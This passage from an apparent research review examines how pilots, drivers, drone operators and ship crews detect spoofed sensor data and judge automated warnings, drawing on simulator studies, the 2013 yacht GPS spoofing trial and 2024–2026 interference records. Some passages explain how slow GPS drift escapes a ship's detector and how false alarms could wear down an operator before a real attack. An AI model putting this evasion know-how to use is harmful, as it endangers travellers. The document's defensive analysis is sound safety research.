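Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, found that pilots coped much better with a false glideslope. The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway at about 3 degrees. In the simulation, the attacker's beam had the correct slope but reached the ground 2.05 kilometres too far along, near the far end of the runway. An aircraft following it stayed 107 metres too high, but it descended at a normal rate and no alarm sounded.

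Thirty Airbus pilots flew this approach, and all realized that something was wrong. Four corrected their height by eye and landed. The other 26 broke off the approach, at an average height of 930 feet and 1.1 miles from the touchdown point. At a normal rate of descent, they were a little over a minute from landing. All 26 landed safely on a later attempt, and only one would still have trusted the glideslope.

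The pilots noticed the problem late because they could not see the lights beside the runway until near the end of the approach, once they were below the clouds. These lights show white when an aircraft is too high and red when it is too low. Many pilots said that everything had seemed fine until they saw them. The attacker could not control the lights, so they worked like the trustworthy second sensor in an automated consistency check. Some pilots pointed out that in very poor visibility they would have had much less to check the beam against, and that a beam leading to a point short of the runway would have been more dangerous.

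This success rate is probably higher than it would be on ordinary flights, because the participants knew that the study concerned cyber-attacks on aircraft systems, although they did not know which attacks to expect or when. On the other hand, each pilot flew without a co-pilot, who might have noticed the error sooner.

### When it matters that people blame a fault

The table shows how far participants got at each step.

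| Study | Looked in the right place | Noticed a problem | Suspected an attack | Acted in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, dirty road | Yes | Yes, once the car swerved | On average, no | Not tested |
| Zhang, stop sign | The video showed the sign | Mostly no | 3 of 57 mentioned an odd sign | Not tested |
| Durieux, student pilots | Mostly at the falsified display | After 47 seconds on average | Not at first | More often with experience |
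| Gontar, false beacon | Yes | Yes, but 6 of 10 misread it | Apparently not | 4 of 10 |
| Smith, false glideslope | Once the runway lights were visible | All 30 | Not measured | All 30 |

Blaming a fault is usually the best first guess, because faults are far more common than attacks. Pilots and drivers also draw on experience to explain what they see. Some of the Airbus pilots had encountered faulty glideslopes in service, and the car owners had presumably driven on ice.

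Mistaking the false beam for a faulty one did no harm in the glideslope study, because the pilots stopped using the beam and landed by other means, which works in either case. Smith and colleagues argue that crews should handle faults and attacks in much the same way, and that training should extend existing fault procedures to cover cases where an attack behaves differently from a fault.

This is sound advice if the pilot distrusts the right instrument and the backup reading is genuine. Some of the student pilots misjudged which instrument to distrust. They started the wrong procedure and ignored correct readings from the backup airspeed indicator or the engine gauge.

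Attacks and faults differ most in the second condition. If two independent instruments each fail once in 10,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight only once in 100 million, so a pilot who loses one can safely rely on the other. But an attacker can falsify both on the same flight. After the false glideslope, eight of the Airbus pilots decided that only the vertical beam was faulty and continued to use the sideways beam of the same landing system. That beam was genuine in the experiment, but a better-equipped attacker might have falsified it too. The six pilots who chose to land by eye avoided this risk, because a radio transmitter could not change what they saw.

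### Long watches

These experiments were short. The driving videos lasted 11 seconds, the student pilots' scenarios 5 to 15 minutes, and the Airbus pilots' flights about half an hour. People who watch for rare events get worse at it over time, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, showed in the 1940s that people miss more signals after they have been watching for a while. The Royal Air Force had become concerned that its radar operators were missing submarines. Mackworth's participants watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps. This happened 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour session. In results published in 1948, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 27 to 28% after that. Most of the decline came about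 half an hour in, which is roughly when the longest of the simulator flights ended.

The cause varies with the task. The factory inspectors mentioned earlier mainly became more reluctant to report a fault. Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that people also become less able to tell targets from other events when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with something they remember. A driver monitoring a self-driving car may be in that position, because nothing on the road shows how the car normally behaves.

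There is evidence that the decrement affects such drivers. In a 2018 experiment by Eric Greenlee and colleagues, people supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and had to report vehicles that were stopped dangerously close to their lane. As the drive went on, they detected fewer of these vehicles and responded more slowly. But these were real hazards in plain view, and the drivers knew what to look for. No experiment seems to have measured how the detection of manipulated sensor data changes over a long watch.

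### Rare targets

People also miss a target more often when it seldom appears, even if they have not been watching for long. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

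Participants gave up the search sooner when the tools were rare, although the tools were no harder to see. In later experiments with X-ray pictures of luggage, participants mainly became less willing to say "yes", so they also raised fewer false alarms. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that some of the misses were hasty key presses. Other researchers, however, found that the effect persisted with more difficult pictures.

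Professionals also miss rare signals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped test mammograms into the normal work of a screening clinic, where fewer than one scan in 100 shows cancer. They reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test scans, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same scans in a session where half showed cancer.

In the simulator studies, by contrast, attacks were very common. The student pilots and the Airbus pilots met one on every scored flight, and Gontar's attacked group met one on two flights out of five. If attacks on real flights are rare, pilots may well miss more of them than these studies suggest. The effect should be strongest for quiet manipulations that people find only by checking, such as a slow drift in position, and weaker for obvious ones, such as those that make a car swerve towards a truck.

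As with the vigilance decrement, no study seems to have tested this directly on manipulated sensor data. The closest is probably a 2018 study by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, which found that people were worse at detecting malicious emails when these were rare. Direct tests may be missing because a realistic experiment takes so much participant time. If each participant spends ten hours in a simulator and meets a single attack, measuring the miss rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 participants and 1,000 hours.

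## Experiments in which people judge a warning

People are poor at watching for rare events, so a common proposal is to have an automated detector monitor the data continuously and a person decide whether each alarm is real. The alarm alerts the person to a possible attack, so they only have to test that suspicion and don't have to notice a problem unprompted or think of an attack as a possible cause.

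### Checking a drone's position by camera

Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, tested this division of work at Duke University. Their 36 participants supervised simulated drones on a map that showed each drone's position as reported by its GPS receiver. They also steered the drones around hazards and counted road intersections in the drones' camera images. After 18 minutes of practice, each participant completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and six warnings and one with six drones and nine warnings.

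Each warning indicated that a particular drone might be under attack. Seven of the 15 warnings were false. In the other eight, false GPS data had turned the drone off course 10 to 20 seconds before the warning. To check a warning, the participant compared the drone's camera picture with the map. The attacker could not alter the picture, so it always showed what the drone was flying over. The participant then either took control of the drone and sent it home, or dismissed the warning.

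| Warning | Judged an attack | Judged a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 78% | 22% |
| False | 16% | 84% |

Participants missed 22% of the real attacks and accepted 16% of the false alarms, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.8. The paper reverses the usual terms, calling the misses false positives and the accepted false alarms false negatives.

This is a good result for people who had other work to do and so little practice. They were not significantly less accurate with six drones than with three, although hazards did much more damage to their drones when they had six. The paper also reports that 12 participants, or 17%, lost at least one drone to an attacker. Twelve of 36 is 33%, so the 17% probably refers to 12 of the 72 sessions.

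Participants who took longer over their checks were right less often (a correlation of −0.375). Zhu and colleagues suggest that early detection is better, but difficult cases probably take longer and cause more errors. If so, telling operators to hurry wouldn't make them more accurate.

The attacks were not subtle, since each turned the drone by 30 to 60 degrees and people can distinguish directions that differ by about 1.8 degrees on average. After flying 100 metres, a drone turned by 30 degrees is 52 metres from where it should be. A drone turned by 1 degree would be only 1.7 metres away, and its camera picture would look almost the same. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence about the slow drifts that are hardest for automated detectors.

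In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues analysed 641 such position checks, apparently by the same 36 people. Participants were wrong in 15% of checks when they compared road patterns, 19% when they used landmarks, and 20% when they used changes of terrain. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) identified two dominant strategies among participants but found no significant difference in how often each led to correct detection.

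The drone's location may matter more than the operator's strategy. A false position is harder to recognize over a uniform grid of streets, which looks much the same from different positions, than over an unusual junction. Elfar and colleagues therefore developed software that plans routes over places where a false position would be easier to recognize, and advises the operator when to check. This could help operators detect smaller deviations, unless the attacker acts mainly between checks.

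### When most warnings are false

More than half of the warnings in the Duke experiment were real, which is very unlikely in practice because attacks are rare. The table shows how often participants' verdicts would be right if their error rates stayed the same.

| Share of warnings that are real | "Attack" verdicts that are right | "False alarm" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 15 | 85% | 77% |
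| 1 in 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 99.7% |

The person's check is equally informative in every row. Participants were 4.9 times as likely to say "attack" after a real warning as after a false one (78% divided by 16%), so an answer of "attack" multiplies the odds of an attack by 4.9. If the odds start at 1 to 99, that answer raises them to only about 1 to 20.

The error rates would probably change. An operator who has found dozens of warnings to be false expects the next one to be false too, and needs stronger evidence before calling it an attack. Sending a drone home also interrupts its mission, which is harder to justify when nearly every recall is unnecessary. The low-prevalence effect would also raise the miss rate.

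Suppose the operator's *d*′ stays at 1.8, but they become reluctant enough to miss half of the real attacks. Signal detection theory predicts that they then accept about 4% of the false alarms instead of 16%. If 1 warning in 100 is real, about 12% of the warnings they judge to be attacks are real, up from 5%. An operator who only wanted to make as few wrong decisions as possible would dismiss about 96% of the real warnings. Most operators would dismiss far fewer, because losing a drone is worse than recalling one unnecessarily.

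### A vague warning to pilots

Airline pilots can't always check a warning as easily as the Duke participants could. In the Munich simulation by Gontar and colleagues, air traffic control warned each pilot on one of two flights, 3 miles before the point where the false beacon made the needle swing round. The controller said the pilots might be under a cyber-attack, but didn't say which system was affected and allowed no further radio contact.

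| Beacon | Turned too early without a warning | Turned too early with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Genuine | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The true warning may have prevented three errors, and the false one may have caused three. Gontar and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant, so both effects are very uncertain. If the same rates held in real flights and 1 warning in 100 were real, 1,000 warnings would prevent about three wrong turns and cause about 270. A vague warning can therefore do harm even when the pilot doesn't fully believe it.

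The false warning also added to the pilots' workload, which they rated at 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 24 on a normal flight. The share of viewing time they spent on speed, height and attitude fell from 60% to 39%. They rated their workload at 49 during an attack without a warning. A correct warning reduced this to 42, probably because it explained what the needle was doing.

Pilots rated their trust in the aircraft's systems at 5.5 out of 7 after a normal flight and 4.0 after an attack without a warning. A single false warning had no clear effect on trust. Gontar and colleagues suggest that the controller's cautious wording may have helped preserve trust, and they expect repeated false warnings to reduce it considerably.

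### Accepting the machine's verdict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking other available information. It can lead a person to accept a false alarm, or to wrongly assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those who worked without the aid. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when accurate gauges contradicted it.

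The first result matters for any plan to combine people with detectors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks, and a person working alone would miss 3%. If their errors were independent, 0.3% of attacks would get past both. But if the person relies on the detector and misses 41% of the attacks it overlooks, 4.1% get past both, nearly 14 times as many. These percentages come from a laboratory task with visible gauges and won't apply directly to a cockpit or control room, but they show how much less watchful people can become when a machine is also monitoring.

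According to Gontar and colleagues, the three pilots who turned too early after a false warning of an attack did so because they were confused. The warning didn't tell them to turn, so unlike some of Skitka's students, they weren't following wrong advice.

### Alarms that pilots turned off

The *cry-wolf effect* is the opposite tendency to respond more slowly to a warning, or ignore it, after several false alarms. Smith and colleagues observed much of this process in simulator flights with 30 Airbus pilots. Besides the false glideslope, they simulated attacks on two collision-warning systems.

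The first system detects nearby aircraft by radio. If another aircraft comes too close, the system tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot must obey within seconds. The simulated attacker transmitted fake signals that appeared to come from nearby aircraft, to try to cause ten alerts during the flight.

All but one of the pilots followed these instructions while the system was fully on, although most realized the other aircraft were not real. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots reduced the system's alerts after an average of 4.5 false instructions, and 11 of them eventually switched it off. Two pilots returned to the departure airport. Afterwards, 29 pilots reported at least some distrust of the system, and one compared the false alerts to "crying wolf".

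The other system warns of approaching ground. During the landing approach, false radar signals triggered an alarm about 500 feet above flat terrain. Twenty pilots broke off their first approach, as their training required, and ten landed despite the alarm. On the second approach, 11 of those 20 switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one broke off again. That pilot switched the system off on the third approach, bringing the number who did so to 12. Again, 29 of the 30 pilots reported at least some distrust.

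The pilots had some reason to switch the alarms off. They had correctly concluded that the alarms were false, and many considered constant interruptions more dangerous than flying without the system. But the 11 pilots who turned off the collision system would have received no warning of a real aircraft. Smith and colleagues did not follow the false alerts with a real one, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the other pilots would have ignored a real alert or responded late.

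All the pilots faced the three attacks in the same order and knew the study was about cyber-attacks, both of which may have made them quicker to distrust an alarm. The number 4.5 also depends on how often the alerts came. Pilots said they normally receive at most one such instruction a year, so several in half an hour were suspicious in themselves. An operator who gets one false alarm a month might keep responding for much longer.

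An attacker could also exploit the cry-wolf effect against a manipulation detector by making small, harmless changes that trigger the alarm until the operator turns it down, then carrying out the real attack. A very sensitive detector makes this easier because smaller changes trigger it.

### Explaining the warning

A more informative warning may reduce both automation bias and the cry-wolf effect, because the person would know what to check. The pilots in the Munich study said they would have liked to know which parts of the aircraft the attack affected and what the consequences might be. Gontar and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a warning that includes the affected system, the probability that the threat is real, and a suggested response.

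In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues studied explanations in a driving simulator. The car drove itself, but the driver had to be ready to take over. Different groups faced different attacks, with or without an explanation from the system, and every driver experienced more than one level of reliability. Preliminary results suggest that explanations improve drivers' understanding of the situation more for some attacks than for others.

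This would make sense if drivers can check some explanations more easily than others. If the car reports that it may have misread a sign, the driver can look at the sign. If it reports that two distance sensors give different readings, the driver can only estimate the true distance by eye. A detailed explanation written from falsified data may also be wrong, and could persuade the driver to accept an error they would otherwise have questioned.

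### Combined error rates

A person who only judges alarms can remove false ones, but can't catch an attack that triggered no alarm. In the Duke experiment, every attack produced a warning. If the detector had missed 10% of the attacks and participants had dismissed 22% of the rest, 30% would have gone unanswered:

1 − 0.90 × 0.78 = 0.30

In return, the person's check reduces false responses. If the detector falsely flags 0.1% of inputs and the person accepts 16% of those alarms, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.016%.

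A designer could also reduce false responses by raising the detector's threshold, without involving a person. For a fair comparison, the next table uses a final false-alarm rate of 0.1% for both arrangements. When a person with the Duke error rates checks the alarms, the detector can use a lower threshold and falsely flag 0.625% of inputs, because the person accepts only 16% of those false alarms. The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width and that the person's errors are independent of the detector's.

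| Detector's *d*′ | Attacks caught by the detector alone | Attacks caught with a person checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 24% |
| 3 | 46% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% |

The person helps a weak detector but makes a very good one worse, because the person would miss 22% of even a perfect detector's correct alarms. The person also has to examine more than six times as many false alarms as the detector would raise alone at the stricter threshold. At ten camera frames a second, the person would face 225 false alarms an hour, far more than the 20 to 30 warnings an hour that the Duke participants handled. Such a detector would have to group its alarms before showing them to anyone.

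The benefit disappears if the person can't distinguish real alarms from false ones. Suppose they accept 80% of each kind. To keep the final false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the weakest detector in the table could falsely flag up to 0.125% of inputs. The detector and person together would then catch 12% of attacks, slightly fewer than the detector alone.

### When a second look is independent

Which of these cases applies depends largely on what the person can look at. The Duke participants compared the GPS position with a camera picture that did not depend on GPS. Some of the Airbus pilots recognized the false collision alerts because air traffic controllers could not see the other aircraft either. Several who landed despite the ground alarm said they could do so because the weather was good, and some pilots said they would be more likely to break off the landing in poor visibility or mountainous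 terrain. A person who can independently check a warning on a clear day may therefore be almost unable to do so in fog.

If an attacker could also replace the drone's video with footage from the false position, the video and the map would agree. The operator would then have good reason to dismiss a correct warning, so comparing the two would do more harm than good. The same can happen when a control-room operator checks an alarm against other readings that pass through the same compromised computer.

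The person's information must also be independent of whatever causes the detector's false alarms. In the Duke experiment, false warnings came on a preset schedule and weren't caused by anything in the scene, so a careful comparison usually showed that all was well. Real detectors often raise false alarms because of glare, a dirty lens or a worn sensor. An operator who sees only the glare-filled picture that triggered the alarm may find it suspicious for the same reason. The 84% success rate with false alarms may therefore overstate how well people would recognize false alarms from a detector that checks images. A driver who can look through the windscreen has a better chance, provided the glare doesn't also dazzle them and they have time to look before the car has to brake.

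## Field evidence: false satellite navigation signals in aviation and shipping

A ship's crew out of sight of land has few ways to check a GPS position. In a June 2013 test, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin broadcast false GPS signals aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht bound from Monaco to Rhodes. The signals led the crew to steer about 700 metres off course, and no alarm sounded.

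The attack on the yacht was subtle and deliberate, and the researchers knew the yacht's true position throughout. Nearly all other field records concern crude spoofing by armed forces that were not targeting the airliners and ships that received the false signals.

### The yacht trial

In the trial described in Bhatti and Humphreys' *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, one antenna on the yacht's upper deck received the genuine satellite signals, and another sent counterfeit ones towards the yacht's GPS antennas above the bridge. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, the counterfeit signals began faintly and slowly overpowered the genuine ones. A jammed receiver can report that it has lost the satellites, but the yacht's receivers still had a good signal and so had no loss to report.

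The researchers then made the displayed position drift slowly to one side of the planned course. The crew steered back towards the course, as they would if a current had pushed the yacht sideways, and the chart showed the yacht returning to it. The yacht had actually been on course already, so each correction took it further off.

In the first stage, the false drift was 0.5 metres a second, or about one knot. The yacht was travelling at roughly 15 knots, so a heading change of less than 4 degrees could cancel it. After about seven minutes the yacht was 200 metres off course. The researchers then raised the drift to 2 metres a second until the error reached 700 metres, and finally held the yacht on a track parallel to the planned one. Todd Humphreys, who led the team, said that everyone aboard could feel the yacht turn while the chart showed a straight line. The crew had ordered those turns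 themselves, so they had no reason to take them as a sign of an attack.

The trial is better evidence about the instruments than about the crew. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reports that the captain and crew knew about the test beforehand and still could not detect the changes of course. Advance warning should make an attack easier to notice, but a crew taking part in an experiment has little reason to stop following the display.

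The spoofing device was on the yacht, which made the attack easier. In Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, Humphreys claims that the attack would have worked from miles away, with radar to track the yacht, but the team did not demonstrate this on the voyage.

### Why the drift looked like a current

Bhatti and Humphreys later ran their own detector on the recorded data. It predicts the ship's position from its compass heading and speed through the water, then uses a chi-squared test to score the difference from the GPS position. Currents and wind also push a ship off its predicted position. Nobody on board measures them directly, so the detector estimates them from the GPS data and cannot easily distinguish a slow false drift from a current.

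Detection depends heavily on how often the detector runs its test. If the tests are very frequent, the position changes too little between them to look surprising. If the gaps are long, an attacker can finish before the next test. For the yacht, the best interval was about 250 seconds, and the researchers tried five different starting times. The detector missed the subtle stage at all five, but at four of them it caught the faster drift before the error reached 700 metres.

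The yacht's speed log was not working, so the researchers assumed a constant speed. A working log probably would not have helped the detector, because it measures speed relative to the water and cannot measure a current.

The result agrees with their calculations. They looked for the test interval that does best against the most dangerous speed of drift, then calculated the chance that a ship would exceed a given safe distance before the detector raised an alarm. The figures below allow one false alarm a month.

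| Distance the ship can safely stray | Chance of exceeding it undetected |
|---|---|
| 400 m or less | over 90% |
| 3 km | 67% |
| 7 km or more | near zero |

A ship in mid-ocean therefore has useful protection, but one approaching a harbour between underwater rocks has almost none. Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors could reliably do better. They suggest adding a GPS receiver with its own spoofing detection. Sail-World reports that Cornell University researchers tested such a receiver on the same yacht a year later.

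Near land, the crew can also compare radar echoes with the coastline on the chart. The two often match poorly even without an attack, because tides move the shoreline and charts lack detail, so many crews don't use this check or wouldn't trust it. The yacht was about 30 miles from Italy, too far out for this check.

A 1995 accident, which Bhatti and Humphreys recount from the official investigation, gives some idea of what an unwarned crew might do. The cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, and the GPS unit began to estimate its position from compass and speed alone. The crew did not notice the change, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off its track. Near Nantucket, the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, and the ship ran aground.

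There was no attacker, but the error grew slowly and the display looked normal, as on the yacht. Shipbuilders have since made the loss of a GPS signal more obvious, but this doesn't help against spoofing because the signal never disappears. One accident cannot show how often crews fail this way, since nobody investigates the voyages on which a navigator notices that a buoy is missing.

### How many flights receive false signals

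Some of the most widely quoted counts of GPS interference in aviation come from SkAI Data Services, which has tracked it since 2024 on its website GPSWise. Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, notes that public maps such as GPSWise and GPSJAM rely on broadcasts from aircraft. Airliners continually transmit their position, usually taken from GPS, through ADS-B. If a spoofed receiver supplies a false position, the aircraft broadcasts it publicly, where anyone can record it.

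MDZ's *Tu avión se desvía 1.000 millas*, which carries BBC reporting, describes a Royal Air Force flight over Estonia with the British defence secretary on board. The aircraft's broadcasts suddenly placed it 300 kilometres away, moving at 11 kilometres an hour over a lake near St Petersburg. No aircraft of that kind can stay in the air at that speed, so even a simple speed check would identify the data as false. More than 100 passenger aircraft also broadcast false positions that day.

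SkAI's figures rose sharply where fighting increased. In the Gulf, 14 flights reported spoofing in January 2026 and 99 in February. War with Iran began on 28 February, and 5,381 flights reported spoofing in March. Cases in the Baltic region rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025.

Other organizations count different things. *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (EconoTimes) gives a total from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, and a much higher estimate from a separate workgroup. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt) gives a more recent SkAI figure and the number of reports received by Traficom, Finland's transport agency.

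| Source | What it counts | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkAI, in Hunt | Flights affected by interference | – | about 900 |
| SkAI, in MDZ | Flights affected by interference, 2026 | – | over 800 |
| Workgroup, in EconoTimes | Estimated spoofed flights in one month | 41,000 | about 1,350 |
| ICAO, in EconoTimes | Interference events, January 2023 to September 2024 | 36,253 | about 57 |
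| Traficom, in Hunt | Reports received in Finland, 2025 | 1,704 | about 5 |

Much of the gap between ICAO's total and the others probably arises because ICAO counts events rather than flights. A transmitter running all day beside a busy route could count as one event but affect hundreds of flights. The SkAI and workgroup figures both count flights and are similar in size, although SkAI's includes jamming and the workgroup's estimate covers only one month.

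Pilots probably don't report most encounters with interference, since they have little reason to report something that happens every day. Finnair's chief flight instructor, Aleksi Kuosmanen, told Hunt that most of the airline's southbound flights from Helsinki encounter spoofing or jamming. If only one in ten of Finnair's roughly 100,000 flights a year did, that would be 10,000 encounters, almost six times the number of reports Traficom received in total.

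Aircraft position broadcasts do not depend on a pilot's decision to report. A position error of 300 kilometres is immediately obvious in them, but an error of 200 metres looks like normal flight.

### From a false position to a false terrain warning

One false GPS signal can cause several errors at once because many aircraft systems use the receiver's output. The receiver supplies time as well as position, so the cockpit clock can jump and the moving map can show the aircraft miles from its real path. Hunt also lists weather radar and passenger Wi-Fi among the affected systems.

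The most alarming effect is on the ground-proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored terrain map. If the false data place the aircraft near a mountain and below its summit, the system sounds a "pull up" warning, even if the aircraft is at a safe height over flat land or sea.

A crew who receive such an order can often tell that it's false, because the map and the clock are wrong as well. An anonymous airline pilot told Hunt that cockpit displays can "become a work of fiction" and that crews sometimes have to switch off terrain alerts. On most airliners, this stops the warnings that depend on the stored map but leaves simpler ones based on a downward-looking radar. The crew still lose the system's ability to look ahead, and have to remember to turn the alerts back on.

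Ron Hay, the president of the international pilots' federation, fears that pilots will become desensitized to terrain warnings. According to a 2026 guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Hunt quotes, crews who lose trust in a system may find that trust hard to regain and may respond differently to the system's alerts.

In the simulator study by Smith and colleagues, pilots reduced their collision alerts after an average of 4.5 false instructions. A pilot who hears one false terrain warning a week on real flights would hear about 50 a year. But Hay had not experienced spoofing himself, and the evidence from real flights, which consists of testimony and official concern, does not show how often crews have ignored a real warning because of earlier false ones.

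On a route where most flights meet interference, a spoofing alarm would usually be right, but the base-rate problem would still affect terrain warnings. Nearly all of them would be false, because real terrain almost never triggers them. A detector that recognized the spoofing and kept the false position from reaching the terrain system would prevent these false warnings, so the crew would not have to judge each one.

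Airlines already cope with a lot of crude spoofing. The Royal Air Force crew used an older navigation system, and Britain's defence ministry said the aircraft was never in danger. Other flights have had to take longer routes or repeat a landing approach, and Finnair suspended its service to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids. Hay described the problem as an operational headache that passengers did not need to worry about.

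Working pilots, like the student pilots in the simulator, may first suspect a fault in the aircraft. MDZ describes how Sam Rutherford lost his navigation systems and autopilot in a four-seat aircraft near the border between Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He thought the aircraft might have a problem until he learned that several airlines in the area were reporting the same trouble. If an attack affected only one aircraft, its pilot would not have such reports from others.

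### Interference as a cause and as a circumstance

On 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air air ambulance hit a mountain near Lincoln, New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, not spoofing it. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, gives the sequence:

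| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:52 | The aircraft leaves Roswell for Ruidoso |
| 23:58 | Recorded ADS-B data thin from every 2–3 seconds to about once a minute |
| 00:00 | The pilot reports the loss of GPS and asks for a heading |
| About 00:05 | An air traffic supervisor contacts the military to stop the jamming |
| 00:07 | ADS-B recording returns to normal |
| 00:08 | The crew report that they can see Ruidoso, and the controller clears them to approach by eye |
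| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that jamming can resume, ADS-B data thin again, and the aircraft starts to descend |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits the mountain, about 230 feet below a radio station at the summit |

The evidence that jamming disrupted GPS is strong. The ADS-B data recovered when the jamming stopped and thinned again when it resumed, and three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. However, a separate tracking device on the King Air reported GPS positions throughout the flight, so the jamming did not disable every receiver on board.

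It is not yet known whether the loss of GPS caused the crash, because the NTSB has not given a probable cause. The crew had received a notice about the jamming before take-off. They chose to approach by eye in clear weather, but there was no moonlight and the mountains lay between them and the airport. The jamming had stopped by the time they made that choice, though the report doesn't establish whether their GPS had recovered.

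They may have had another reason to fly by eye. The rules forbid both instrument approaches at Ruidoso without a local air-pressure reading for setting the altimeter, and the airport's automatic weather station was out of service. To show that jamming caused the crash, investigators would have to establish that the aircraft would probably have avoided the mountain with working GPS. A terrain-warning system would bear directly on that question, but the preliminary report does not mention one.

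Accounts of the preliminary report differ in the role they give to jamming. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, writes that jamming caused the GPS to malfunction, which the ADS-B data support. The US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) warns its flight crews that jamming may have contributed to the loss of navigation. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), from Humphreys's group in Texas, claims that the NTSB has for the first time found jamming to be a factor in an accident, but the preliminary report contains no such finding.

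The laboratory also gives a reason for some of the jamming. Humphreys says the Army, which tests spoofing signals at the nearby White Sands range, placed jammers around the edge to drown those signals out before they could mislead civilian aircraft. This approach assumes that a missing position is safer than a false one, because a crew can see that GPS has failed and navigate another way. The crash investigation may show how well crews can do that at night near mountains.

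Interference also preceded the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024. According to Hunt's summary of Kazakhstan's preliminary report, the crew lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near Grozny, where they were trying to land in fog. They gave up after two attempts, turned back and later lost the aircraft's main controls. At least 38 of the 67 people on board died. Russia's president later said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Two specialists told Hunt that without the interference the aircraft would probably have landed safely at Grozny. If they are right, the interference contributed to the crash, although it did not disable the controls.

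Shipping accidents are also hard to attribute to false GPS signals. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and in June the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz. News reports linked both accidents to GPS interference in the area. After the collision, the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry said that early information pointed to a misjudgement aboard one of the ships, but this does not establish whether instruments on the bridge showed a false position. No investigators' report yet seems to have attributed a shipping accident in 2025 or 2026 to false GPS signals.

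False GPS signals are more likely to make a ship run aground than collide with another ship. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that the radar functions used to avoid other ships do not need GPS, and the crew can also look out of the window. Neither radar nor downward-looking sonar shows a shoal ahead, so a crew near shallow water depends much more on the ship's position on the chart.

### What the records leave out

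In September 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FAA had no defined way to monitor and detect all threats to aviation radio signals in real time (*Aviation Cybersecurity*, 2026). *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) adds that the FAA had not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight systems GAO reviewed. GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation agreed with all of them.

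GAO focused mainly on communications, including the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, but also covered satellite navigation. It did not test how well cockpit instruments or pilots detect spoofing, so it has no error rate for either.

According to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, monitoring tools exist, but the FAA lacks them, and its officials said budget limits were a key reason. The FAA can therefore investigate an incident only after someone reports it. GAO's examples were hard to overlook. Spoofing around Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures, and jamming at Denver the same year disrupted navigation and onboard safety systems.

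Most recorded spoofing is easy to notice because armed forces broadcast false signals over a wide area to mislead drones and missiles, and have no need to hide this from passing airliners. A subtle attacker would have to follow one target and adjust the signal to its movements, as the researchers on the yacht did. If the attack worked, the crew would have nothing to report, and the position their ship or aircraft broadcast would look normal.

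The absence of subtle attacks from the records is therefore weak evidence about how many there have been. Suppose someone notices and reports one such attack in 20. If there were ten in a year, the chance that none would enter the records is 60%. With nearly 60 attacks, the chance would still be 5%. There may also have been no attacks at all, and the effort of following a single target is a reason to expect few.

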